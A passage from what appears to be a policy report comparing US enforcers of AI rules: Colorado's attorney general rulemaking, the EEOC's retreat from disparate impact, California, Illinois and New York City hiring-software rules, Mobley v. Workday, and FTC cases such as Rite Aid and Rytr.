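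The other disputed term was "meaningful human review". The statute requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence, has enough information to understand the output, and does not default to it. The Chamber complained that the interim draft was too prescriptive, arguing that the statute requires only the training and the authority. The adopted rules add deadlines of 10 days for a deployer to confirm a request for review and 45 days to complete the review. They also bar AI from assisting in the review, which goes further than the statute's wording.

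A deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could become a large loophole. The August draft tied a presumption about commercial reasonableness to whether the decision concerned a "basic human need". SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms and banks, wanted this phrase limited to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and wanted the rules to say clearly that it did not cover lending.

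The Chamber also asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first duties under them. The office replied in a cover letter that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and use appropriate discretion while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that such a statement doesn't bind future decisions. He is right, especially since term limits require Weiser to leave office in January 2027 and a successor will enforce the rules. But the legislature wrote the January start date into the statute, and an attorney general probably couldn't postpone those duties by rule.

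The office responded to other points by changing the text, and the Chamber acknowledged that several revisions were constructive. It welcomed the interim draft's choice between two proposed standards for material influence, and a clarification that people cannot demand corrections to opinions, predictions or scores. It still opposed requiring deployers to name their data sources, including individual data brokers, and to show people their final scores on request. It argued that someone could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a company's fraud or credit model.

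Consumer groups pushed the other way. In joint comments, the privacy organization EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay asked the office to close loopholes in the statute (EPIC, 2026). The office wrote its rules in about six months, and they are quite demanding for such a narrow law.

### Whether a court has suspended enforcement

The court order of April 27 blocked enforcement of the 2024 law, but its effect on SB 26-189 is less certain. Mills reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's suit, and Staney wrote in December that a court order keeps enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's challenge. But KPA describes an order against the original law and says the new law has superseded the litigation's immediate practical effect. The order came 17 days before Polis signed SB 26-189, so it could apply to the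 new law only if its wording covered later amendments or the parties agreed to extend it.

The attorney general's office has acted as though the new law will apply on schedule. In September its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gave January 1, 2027 as the effective date and mentioned no suspension. The office's promise to focus on egregious violations also suggests that it thinks it has at least some ability to enforce the law. This evidence is weaker than a court document, and the suspension of the new law remains unconfirmed. Even if the court has suspended enforcement, the duties still begin in January, and a company that ignored them could face a case later if xAI lost.

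### The wrong agency or the wrong moment?

One reading of these events is that the attorney general's office was poorly suited to enforce SB 24-205. Consumer protection lawyers are used to asking whether a company misled its customers, which takes different skills from measuring whether a hiring tool disadvantages older people. A civil rights agency might have built expertise and a constituency that would defend the law.

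There is little evidence that choosing the attorney general as enforcer explains what went wrong. The office has no record of failure because it never had a chance to enforce SB 24-205, and the legislature chose the same office to enforce the replacement law. The law's opponents mostly complained about its content. For example, lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) welcomed the removal of duties that had been "very difficult to comply with", and Executive Order 14365 criticized the ban on algorithmic discrimination itself. If Colorado had given the same duties to its civil rights agency, xAI could have sued that agency instead.

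The breadth and novelty of the duty in SB 24-205 seem to explain the opposition better than the choice of agency does, though it is too sweeping to say that any agency would have met the same opposition. Colorado's insurance commissioner has had power over discriminatory algorithms since 2021, and the legislature left that power alone in 2026 while it dismantled the general law. The insurance law covers a single industry that is used to close supervision, whereas SB 24-205 created a new duty for many industries at once, which gave it far more opponents. In California, the state civil rights regulator's rules on automated hiring took effect in October 2025. Seyfarth, a law firm, says they mainly clarify that existing discrimination law applies to software.

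Giving only the attorney general the power to enforce SB 24-205 did matter in one respect, because his promise not to enforce it was enough to leave the whole law without effect for the summer. If a civil rights agency or rejected applicants had also been able to sue, companies would still have had to prepare for June 30.

The law's place in the consumer protection code may also have influenced which provisions survived. Notices, explanations and corrections are familiar consumer remedies, and legislators could keep them while removing the civil rights duty, without having to find a new agency. The attorney general can therefore penalize an employer that fails to send a rejected applicant the required letter, but he cannot use SB 26-189 against an employer that sends every letter on time and whose software still ranks older people last. That case has to proceed under anti-discrimination law.

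## Automated hiring under civil rights agencies and a city consumer department

In the United States, an applicant who thinks hiring software has discriminated against her can complain to several agencies. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal laws on job discrimination, and most states have a civil rights agency that enforces state law. New York City's consumer department enforces a city law specifically on hiring software. These agencies deal with much the same harm, so comparing them shows fairly directly how much the choice of enforcer matters. None has a strong record on hiring software so far, but the reasons differ.

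### How the EEOC handles a complaint

The EEOC's process usually starts with a charge, a formal complaint against an employer. An applicant has 180 days after a rejection to file one, or 300 days in states whose own agency enforces a similar law. The EEOC notifies the employer, may offer mediation, and can then demand documents and interview witnesses. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the employer discriminated, it must first try to negotiate a settlement. If the talks fail, it can sue a private employer or leave the applicant to do so. She has 90 days to sue after receiving a notice of her right to do so.

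The agency can also open a case on its own initiative, which is useful when victims don't know what happened to them. But it has little time to look for cases. The EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026) reports an average of more than 80,000 charges and 250,000 inquiries a year, and says the agency cannot give every charge the same attention.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Hiring software may learn from past hires that an unbroken work history predicts success, and so give lower scores to women who took time off to raise children. This is more likely than an explicit instruction to reject women, which most hiring software does not contain. A law that punished only intentional discrimination would not cover the lower scores, because nobody intended them.

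The doctrine of disparate impact covers such cases because it looks at effects rather than intent. The Supreme Court established it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) recounts. Under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination by race, sex, religion or national origin, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the unequal effect. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally good alternative with a less unequal effect.

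The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies issued in 1978, include a rule of thumb for deciding which gaps in selection rates deserve attention. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths (80%) of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for jobs at a company, and its software passes 180 of the men and 84 of the women on to a recruiter:

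- The selection rate for men is 180 ÷ 600, or 30%.
- The selection rate for women is 84 ÷ 400, or 21%.
- The impact ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70, which is below 0.80.

The software would have had to pass 96 women to reach the four-fifths line, and 120 to pass both groups at the same rate. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 500 times, so an investigator would have good reason to ask how the scoring works. The ratio is much weaker evidence when few people apply. If 20 men and 10 women apply and the software passes six men and two women, the ratio is 0.67, but passing one more woman would make the rates equal.

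The rule doesn't settle a case, because a ratio below 0.80 can be lawful if the employer can justify the tool, and a higher ratio can still support a claim if there are enough applicants to rule out chance.

The Uniform Guidelines also don't cover age, although anyone can do the same calculation for applicants over 40. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims about age in 2005, but it gave employers an easier defence, which is that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have since held that only existing employees can bring such claims. An older applicant whom software ranks last may therefore be able to bring this federal claim in California but not in Illinois.

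### iTutorGroup

In 2022, the EEOC brought its best-known case on hiring software, which required no statistics. It sued iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China, alleging that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered this by submitting two applications that were identical except for the birth date. Only the one with the later birth date got an interview.

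The company settled in 2023 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 rejected applicants, or at most about $1,800 each. It also agreed to anti-discrimination training and several years of monitoring if it hired in the United States again.

This was a good result for the victims, but it is little evidence of the EEOC's ability to deal with modern AI. The alleged rule was simple and explicit, so the case was about intentional discrimination. It would be much harder to catch software that had learned to mark down older people from subtler clues, such as the year of a degree, by changing one field on a form. The agency also depended on an applicant who was suspicious enough to run her own experiment.

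### The federal retreat

The EEOC was preparing for the harder cases. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency's previous enforcement plan, from 2023, included investigating whether AI used in job advertisements, recruiting and hiring had an adverse impact. The agency had also published guidance on applying disparate impact to algorithms, but deleted it after President Trump returned to office.

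Trump removed two of the EEOC's Democratic commissioners in January 2025, which left the commission without a quorum until October. In April 2025, his Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to avoid using disparate impact as far as possible. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. One of the removed commissioners, Jocelyn Samuels, challenged her dismissal in court but dropped the suit after the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* in Today's General Counsel.

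The EEOC's enforcement plan of June 4, 2026 formalized its retreat from disparate impact. The agency will not start, develop or continue lawsuits based on the theory, and will eliminate it from investigations "to the maximum degree possible". The plan doesn't mention AI. The agency's separate strategic plan discusses AI but doesn't include it in any priority or performance measure, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis.

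The EEOC's stated reasons are that intentional discrimination is inherently worse and that its resources are limited. The resource argument is weak for software. One product may score applicants for thousands of employers, so a single investigation could help far more people than a case against one prejudiced manager.

Five days later the Justice Department published a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race to equalize results. It also proposed a much easier test for employers, who would need to show only that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. The company in the example above could meet that test by showing that its scores help recruiters get through 1,000 applications. The rejected women would have to prove that the scoring directly caused the gap and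 identify another method that works equally well with a smaller gap, and the vendor would have most of the data they needed.

The opinion's concern about incentives has merit. The easiest way to raise a ratio from 0.70 to 0.80 is to give women extra points, and Title VII forbids adjusting test scores by sex or race. But an employer can lawfully remove a feature that doesn't predict job performance, such as a gap in work history. The employer would not find that feature without comparing results by sex.

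The opinion doesn't change Title VII or end disparate impact claims by private plaintiffs or under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). It mainly affects federal agencies. OPM, the federal personnel office, has removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its rules. The EEOC planned to rescind the Guidelines' interpretive parts through a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. The four-fifths rule may therefore soon lose its federal endorsement, although courts, states and statisticians could keep using it.

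By contrast, on June 24, 2026, the White House office that reviews paperwork approved employers' record-keeping duties under the guidelines without change until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). Employers are therefore still supposed to keep the records that would reveal a disparate impact, but the main federal agency with the power to demand those records has promised not to sue over disparate impact.

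The EEOC is also collecting less information. On December 8, 2026, it voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Investigators had used the reports to decide which employers to examine. Chair Andrea Lucas replied that the agency can still subpoena such data, but a subpoena helps only once the agency already suspects an employer. For hiring software, the loss is limited because the reports covered employees rather than applicants whom software had rejected, and did not include age.

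A future commission could reverse much of this, but the episode shows how little protection the EEOC has from a change of president. In its enforcement plan, the EEOC states that it will use its discretion to advance the administration's policy objectives. According to the EEOC, it can issue binding regulations on age and disability discrimination, but under Title VII it can do so only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. A commission that wanted to regulate racial bias in hiring software would therefore have to rely largely on guidance, which a later commission could delete.

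### California and Illinois

State civil rights agencies do not depend on the EEOC's interpretation of federal law. California's Civil Rights Department enforces the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act against employers with at least five employees. Its 2025 rules on automated decision systems apply the Act to any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. The rules cover résumé screeners, video interview software and tools that decide who sees a job advertisement.

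The rules require employers to keep the data from these systems for four years, along with applications and other personnel records. A vendor may update its model every few months, so an investigator who starts work a year after a rejection can learn little from testing the current version. But with the stored inputs and scores, she can calculate the selection rates for the version that rejected the applicant.

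In a discrimination case under California's rules, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to both the claim and the defence, including how good the testing was, how recent it was and what the employer did about the results. The rules don't require testing, so they are less demanding than Colorado's repealed AI law, which required annual impact assessments. But an employer that never tested will have to explain that to a judge, and one that found a ratio of 0.70 and did nothing may be in a worse position.

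The rules also make it easier to hold vendors responsible. They define an employer's agent as anyone who carries out functions such as recruiting or screening on the employer's behalf, including through an automated system. The California Supreme Court had ruled in 2023 that a business acting as an employer's agent can be liable for discrimination. A software company that screens applicants could therefore have to defend a claim alongside the employer, though it could still argue that it only sold a tool and didn't do the screening.

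Illinois made a shorter change to its Human Rights Act through HB 3773, in force since January 1, 2026. Employers violate civil rights under the law if their use of AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and other employment decisions "has the effect" of discriminating against a protected group. The law also bans using zip codes as a proxy for such groups. It covers effects without mentioning intent, so a shift in federal doctrine should not weaken it. The duty falls on the employer, who can't escape it by blaming a vendor. HB 3773 lacks California's four-year rule on system data.

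Illinois's advantage is that employers must tell people when they use AI for these decisions, and failing to do so is itself a violation. The law leaves the timing and form of the notice to rules by the state's Department of Human Rights. California's civil rights rules require no such notice, so an applicant there may have strong rights over an AI system without knowing that the employer uses one.

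Neither state appears to have announced a case on hiring software under these provisions. This is only weak evidence against the agencies, because the provisions are new and discrimination investigations are slow and mostly confidential. But it means the evidence for state civil rights agencies is still limited to their legal powers. California's agency is probably better placed to bring a large case, because it can investigate on its own initiative, take employers to court and rely on four years of stored data.

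### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City tried to solve the problem with disclosure instead. Its council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must post a summary of the results. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

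The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. For tools that produce scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example, so the company there would have to publish a ratio of 0.70 for women. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so it would not stop the company from using the tool. The audit also leaves out age and disability, so software that ranks everyone over 50 at the bottom could still have perfect published ratios.

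The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces these duties, relying mainly on complaints. It can impose penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so using a tool for a month without an audit could cost at most about $44,000. The department does not decide whether a tool discriminates, so it has no power to act on an audit's findings. It directs people who complain of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

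Two studies have looked at whether employers comply. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators, acting as job seekers, searched for the required disclosures from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

The study does not treat these figures as proof of mass lawbreaking, because the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. If an employer's website has no audit on it, a visitor can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, has decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or is breaking the law. The study's title is its term for this ambiguity.

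Nearly all the audits that the students did find reported ratios above 0.80. The tools may have been that good, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. If it published a ratio of 0.70, rejected women could use that as evidence in a lawsuit. The fine for not publishing is small compared with that risk. Public audits are therefore likely to make hiring software look fairer than it is.

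The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, had better access. His December 2025 report covered the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These were only potential violations, but differences of judgment are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

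The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized both the complaint handling and the accuracy of the compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department received only two complaints about hiring tools during the period, perhaps partly because the city's 311 hotline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls on the subject, a figure Employsome also cites. A better hotline would not have helped applicants who didn't know that an employer had used AI. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often didn't know because employers didn't disclose it, which also made it hard for the department to spot violations.

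Relying on complaints to enforce a duty of disclosure has a basic flaw. If an employer posts nothing, applicants have no reason to suspect that software was involved, so they are less likely to complain than if it had posted a poor audit.

The audit made 13 recommendations. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city promised improvements, and AI Audits USA reports that the department committed to more proactive enforcement. Compliance advisers have predicted much tougher enforcement in 2026, but they have an interest in saying so. Meanwhile, the New York City Council has passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

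The problem lay partly in the law, not only in the choice of a consumer department. The Commission on Human Rights would have known more about discrimination and could have used a bad ratio in a case, but under the same law it too would have had to wait for complaints about secret software. Whoever enforces the law needs the power to ask employers what they use and to reject the answer that a tool is out of scope.

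| | EEOC | California Civil Rights Department | Illinois Department of Human Rights | New York City consumer department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it act on unequal effects alone? | Federal law allows it, but the agency has stopped suing | Yes | Yes | No, only on missing audits and notices |
| Must employers tell applicants about the software? | No | Not under the civil rights rules | Yes | Yes, ten business days ahead |
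| Main source of evidence | Employers' selection records and subpoenas | Four years of system data, plus any bias tests | The department's own investigation | Published annual audits, without age or disability |
| Known results on hiring software | iTutorGroup settlement, 2023 | None announced | None announced | One case of non-compliance found in 32 reviews |

### What Mobley v. Workday adds

An applicant brought the most important American case on hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its recommendation system discriminates by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs over 40 have joined him and say they applied for hundreds of jobs and almost never got an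 interview.

Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, rather than the employers. Workday replied that it doesn't hire anyone. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley, and in 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it their traditional job of screening applicants. Seyfarth notes that the judge wanted to avoid a loophole in liability. Without vendor liability, applicants would have nobody to sue, because an employer could say it didn't design the tool and the vendor could say it didn't reject anyone.

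Suing the vendor also helped to reveal the alleged pattern. Each employer had rejected Mobley once, which proves nothing. He suspected the software only because the same company's system had handled many of his applications. An agency that investigates one charge against one employer at a time could easily miss the pattern.

In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants too. People who had applied through Workday at age 40 or older since September 24, 2020 could join until March 7, 2026, according to a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers carried by the radio station KCCR. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the number of eligible people could be very large.

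Notifying people who might join the case was difficult. According to the legal research service Midpage's summary of the case, some employers can switch Workday's AI features on and off, so applying through a Workday site doesn't prove that AI scored an application. The judge accepted that disclosing Workday's general customer list could harm the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* would instead require people who wanted to join to type in the names of employers they had applied to. Someone who had sent out 200 applications over five years would have to remember those names.

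In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). These include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that at a hearing the judge called this argument "odd", since it would seem to expose the company to the laws of every other state and country instead.

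No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates, and the company denies it. When the judge let others join the age claim, she gave more weight to the plaintiffs' account of the products than to Workday's evidence, and Workday can try to break up the group later. But the suit has continued even though the EEOC, which once supported it, abandoned the legal theory behind it. The best argument for letting victims as well as agencies sue is that victims' suits can continue when an agency changes its position.

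Private lawsuits are still a poor substitute for an agency. Seyfarth explains that the EEOC historically concentrated on hiring partly because private lawyers avoided large hiring cases, which are expensive and involve victims who are hard to identify. More than three years after Mobley sued, nobody outside the case knows the selection rates by age. An agency with an engineer and subpoena power might have obtained them within months.

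### Strengths and blind spots

Civil rights agencies have three advantages over the other candidates for this work. Their staff understand discrimination law, including how to tell a meaningful gap between groups from a chance one and when an employer's justification is good enough. They can win remedies for victims, such as back pay or a job offer, whereas fines under Local Law 144 go to the city. They can also force an employer to change or drop the tool.

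The great weakness of these agencies is that they rely on complaints. Telling applicants about the software only partly fixes this, because each applicant still sees only her own result. The stronger remedy would be for agencies to routinely collect selection rates from large employers and vendors, and to open cases where the rates suggest discrimination. California's stored data would make this feasible, though the state's agency would need statisticians as well as lawyers, and a list of which employers use which software. Equality bodies in the European Union may get closer to this through new rights to demand documentation on high-risk AI.

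The legal test is narrower than the investigative powers. Disparate impact compares groups, so it applies only when one group does worse than another. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered all of an interview app's questions in German and scored six out of nine for competence in English. If software like this scores everyone more or less at random, its impact ratios will be close to 1.0 and a bias audit will show no problem. No protected group will have a claim, even though thousands of good applicants may lose jobs because of the software.

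A civil rights agency also has no rate to calculate and no mandate to act when one popular product rejects the same people everywhere for a harmless quirk, such as an unusual résumé layout. This is even more true of a cyberattack or a pathogen, whose victims may be anyone nearby.

Some of its methods could still be useful to a different agency. A duty to preserve data would help anyone reconstruct what a model did before its developer updated it. An agency dealing with an unsafe product could also ask whether an equally good alternative would have done less harm, with or without a protected group. But the interview app needs an enforcer who can go beyond whether it treated groups equally and ask the more basic question of whether it measures English at all. Its customers presumably believed it did when they paid for it.

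## The FTC, state attorneys general and AI as a consumer product

The interview app that scored answers in German as competent English would be an easier case for a consumer protection authority than for a civil rights agency, because the authority wouldn't have to compare groups of applicants. If the vendor told employers that the app measures English and it doesn't, the employers paid for something they didn't get. Most AI companies make claims about their products in advertisements, privacy policies or safety pages, so consumer protection authorities could start work on AI without a new law.

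### Two tests from an old statute

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices without mentioning any particular technology. The two words have separate legal tests.

A practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. A claim or omission is material if it would probably affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

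A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote this test into the FTC Act in 1994, after critics had complained for years that the FTC used the word "unfair" too freely.

Both tests could apply to the chatbot that encourages a child to hurt herself. If the company advertised it as safe for teenagers when its own tests showed otherwise, the advertisement would be deceptive. Even if the company promised nothing, the FTC could argue that the practice was unfair, because the injury is substantial and a family cannot avoid a danger that only the company knows about. The company would reply that millions of people benefit from the chatbot. But the FTC could compare it with a safer version of the same product and weigh the injury against what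 the missing safeguard would have cost.

Nearly every state has a similar statute, which its attorney general enforces. The federal Act does not cover banks, airlines or most nonprofits.

### What the FTC can demand

| Tool | What the FTC can do with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information order | Make companies answer questions for a study, without suspecting any of them of a violation | Usually leads to a report, which may take years |
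| Civil investigative demand (a kind of subpoena) | Demand documents, written answers and testimony in an investigation | If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a judge to enforce it |
| Consent order | Settle with a company on terms that often last 20 years | Binds only that company |
| Ban | Stop a company from using or selling a technology | The company has to agree, or the FTC has to win its case |
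| Deletion | Make a company destroy data and the models it built from them | Cannot recall copies that other people already have |
| Civil penalty | Seek a fine in court | Unavailable for most first violations |

A serious limit on the FTC is that it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. If a company falsely advertises that its AI tutor raises exam results, the FTC can order it to stop. If the company then breaks the order, the penalty can be just over $53,000 per violation, at the 2025 rate. A first offence can lead to a fine if the company also broke a specific FTC rule or a statute such as the federal children's privacy law.

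Refunds for the tutor's customers are also hard to get. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the FTC's practice of going straight to federal court for refunds. In most cases the agency must now win an administrative case, then show a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies sometimes agree to pay anyway. Many state attorneys general can seek penalties for a first violation, so they are sometimes a greater financial threat than the FTC.

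Model deletion is the remedy most specific to AI. A company that deletes only the data it collected improperly keeps the model trained on that data, so it still has most of the benefit. In 2021 the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete both the user pictures it had used to build facial recognition models and the models themselves.

Deletion works well for a small model with one source of improper data. It would be much harder to justify for a frontier model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train if only a tiny fraction of its data were improper, and a judge would probably look for a milder remedy. Deletion also achieves little once a developer has released a model's weights, because anyone may have a copy.

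### Rite Aid

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. Two contractors helped build its database of "persons of interest", with photographs, names and other details such as criminal background, according to The Record. When a camera captured a customer who resembled someone in the database, the system alerted employees, who might follow or search the customer, or call the police.

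Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid's 'Reckless' Use* (2023) reports thousands of false matches. According to the FTC's complaint, one database entry triggered more than 900 alerts in five days at more than 130 stores across the country. Employees also searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

The FTC brought its case in December 2023 and argued that Rite Aid's failure to take reasonable precautions was unfair. Each part of the test had evidence behind it:

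- **Substantial injury:** Employees wrongly accused customers, searched them or made them leave, sometimes in front of their families.
- **Not reasonably avoidable:** Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it.
- **Not outweighed by benefits:** Catching shoplifters has value, but Rite Aid could have kept much of it while checking the system's accuracy, rejecting blurry photographs and training its staff.

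Rite Aid settled FTC allegations about its use of facial recognition. EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* describes an order that bans the company from using facial recognition for five years and requires independent assessments and the deletion of the customer images and any algorithms developed from them. If Rite Aid later used another biometric surveillance system, it would have to tell the customers whose information it processed. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* adds that the company would need a monitoring programme for certain future uses.

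The settlement included no fine, although the FTC also accused Rite Aid of breaking an earlier order on data security. The company was in bankruptcy at the time. It said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. Because Rite Aid settled, no judge decided whether the FTC had applied the unfairness test correctly.

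The case also concerned discrimination, although it was not brought under civil rights law. The FTC said the system's errors fell unfairly on Black, Asian, Latino and female customers. According to the complaint, about 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were not. Rite Aid had not tested the technology for accuracy or bias, as EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* notes.

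The FTC could use the racial pattern to show how serious the injury was, but it didn't need to prove discrimination. A white customer whom the system wrongly flagged suffered the same kind of injury. Unfairness therefore covers tools that work badly, whether or not they discriminate. But the FTC has no duty to look for discrimination, and a commission that doesn't want to can leave it out of every case.

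### The Rytr order, adopted and withdrawn

In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the customer-review feature in Rytr's AI writing assistant produced false and deceptive reviews, according to Alston & Bird. A subscriber could enter a product's name and a few words and receive a detailed review describing experiences that nobody had reported. The case was part of Operation AI Comply, a sweep against five companies. Most of the cases involved more familiar frauds, such as fake business opportunities (Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*).

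In December 2024 the FTC finalized an order barring Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner in the minority, dissented. He became chair the next month, when President Trump took office.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to undo those that unduly burdened AI innovation. On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside the Rytr order, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Ferguson and one other Republican, the only sitting members of the five-seat commission (Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*, 2025), concluded that the facts in the complaint had never amounted to a violation. The FTC's head of consumer protection objected to condemning a technology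 "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

Ferguson's side had a reasonable legal argument. The 2024 case relied more on what subscribers might do with the reviews than on evidence that shoppers had read them and lost money. A review generator also has honest uses, such as helping customers write up their real opinions. And fake reviews remained illegal, because the FTC had adopted a separate rule in August 2024 that lets it seek penalties from businesses that write, buy or sell them.

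The evidence against Rytr was the same in 2025 as in 2024, but the FTC had new leadership and the president wanted something different from it. Companies now know that the FTC can undo a 20-year order after one year. Deception cases seem more durable. In February 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC finalized an order against DoNotPay, another company in the sweep, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer".

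The withdrawal could also affect how the FTC treats dangerous models. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) reads it as ruling out theories that depend mainly on speculative misuse by downstream users. On that reading, the FTC could hardly call a model's release unfair on the ground that a customer might use the model to design a pathogen. But the statute covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so a later commission could disagree.

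### From companion chatbots to safety incidents

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or romantic partner. It asked how the companies tested for harm to children and teenagers, made money from the time users spent chatting, designed and approved characters, enforced age limits and used what people told the chatbots.

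The orders suited a problem the agency didn't yet understand, because they let it compare seven companies without accusing any of them. But the process is slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020, and its staff published the resulting report in September 2024, almost four years later.

Companies may respond sooner than that. In November 2025 Character Technologies stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The inquiry may have contributed, but so may parents' lawsuits against the company.

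The FTC's next investigation, which began in the summer of 2026, was broader and more adversarial, and concerned several AI companies. On October 14, 2026, the agency sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also planned to question other AI organizations and to make senior executives testify.

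The request for marketing materials suggests how the FTC could bring a consumer protection case over a hacking incident. The agency could compare what a company told customers about safety with what its engineers knew. That would be a conventional deception claim and would not depend on the theory of speculative misuse that the FTC rejected in Rytr.

Ferguson led the withdrawal of the Rytr order and, only ten months later, this investigation. The July breach gave him better evidence of harm than the Rytr complaint had. But the administration had also taken a harder line on AI companies, and Ferguson co-chairs Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which had just told the industry to report and fix incidents immediately. An agency this close to the White House can move fast when the president wants action, and a company might reasonably expect it to stop just as fast.

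### State attorneys general

State attorneys general have settled AI cases under general consumer law. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that the software makes up. Texas alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

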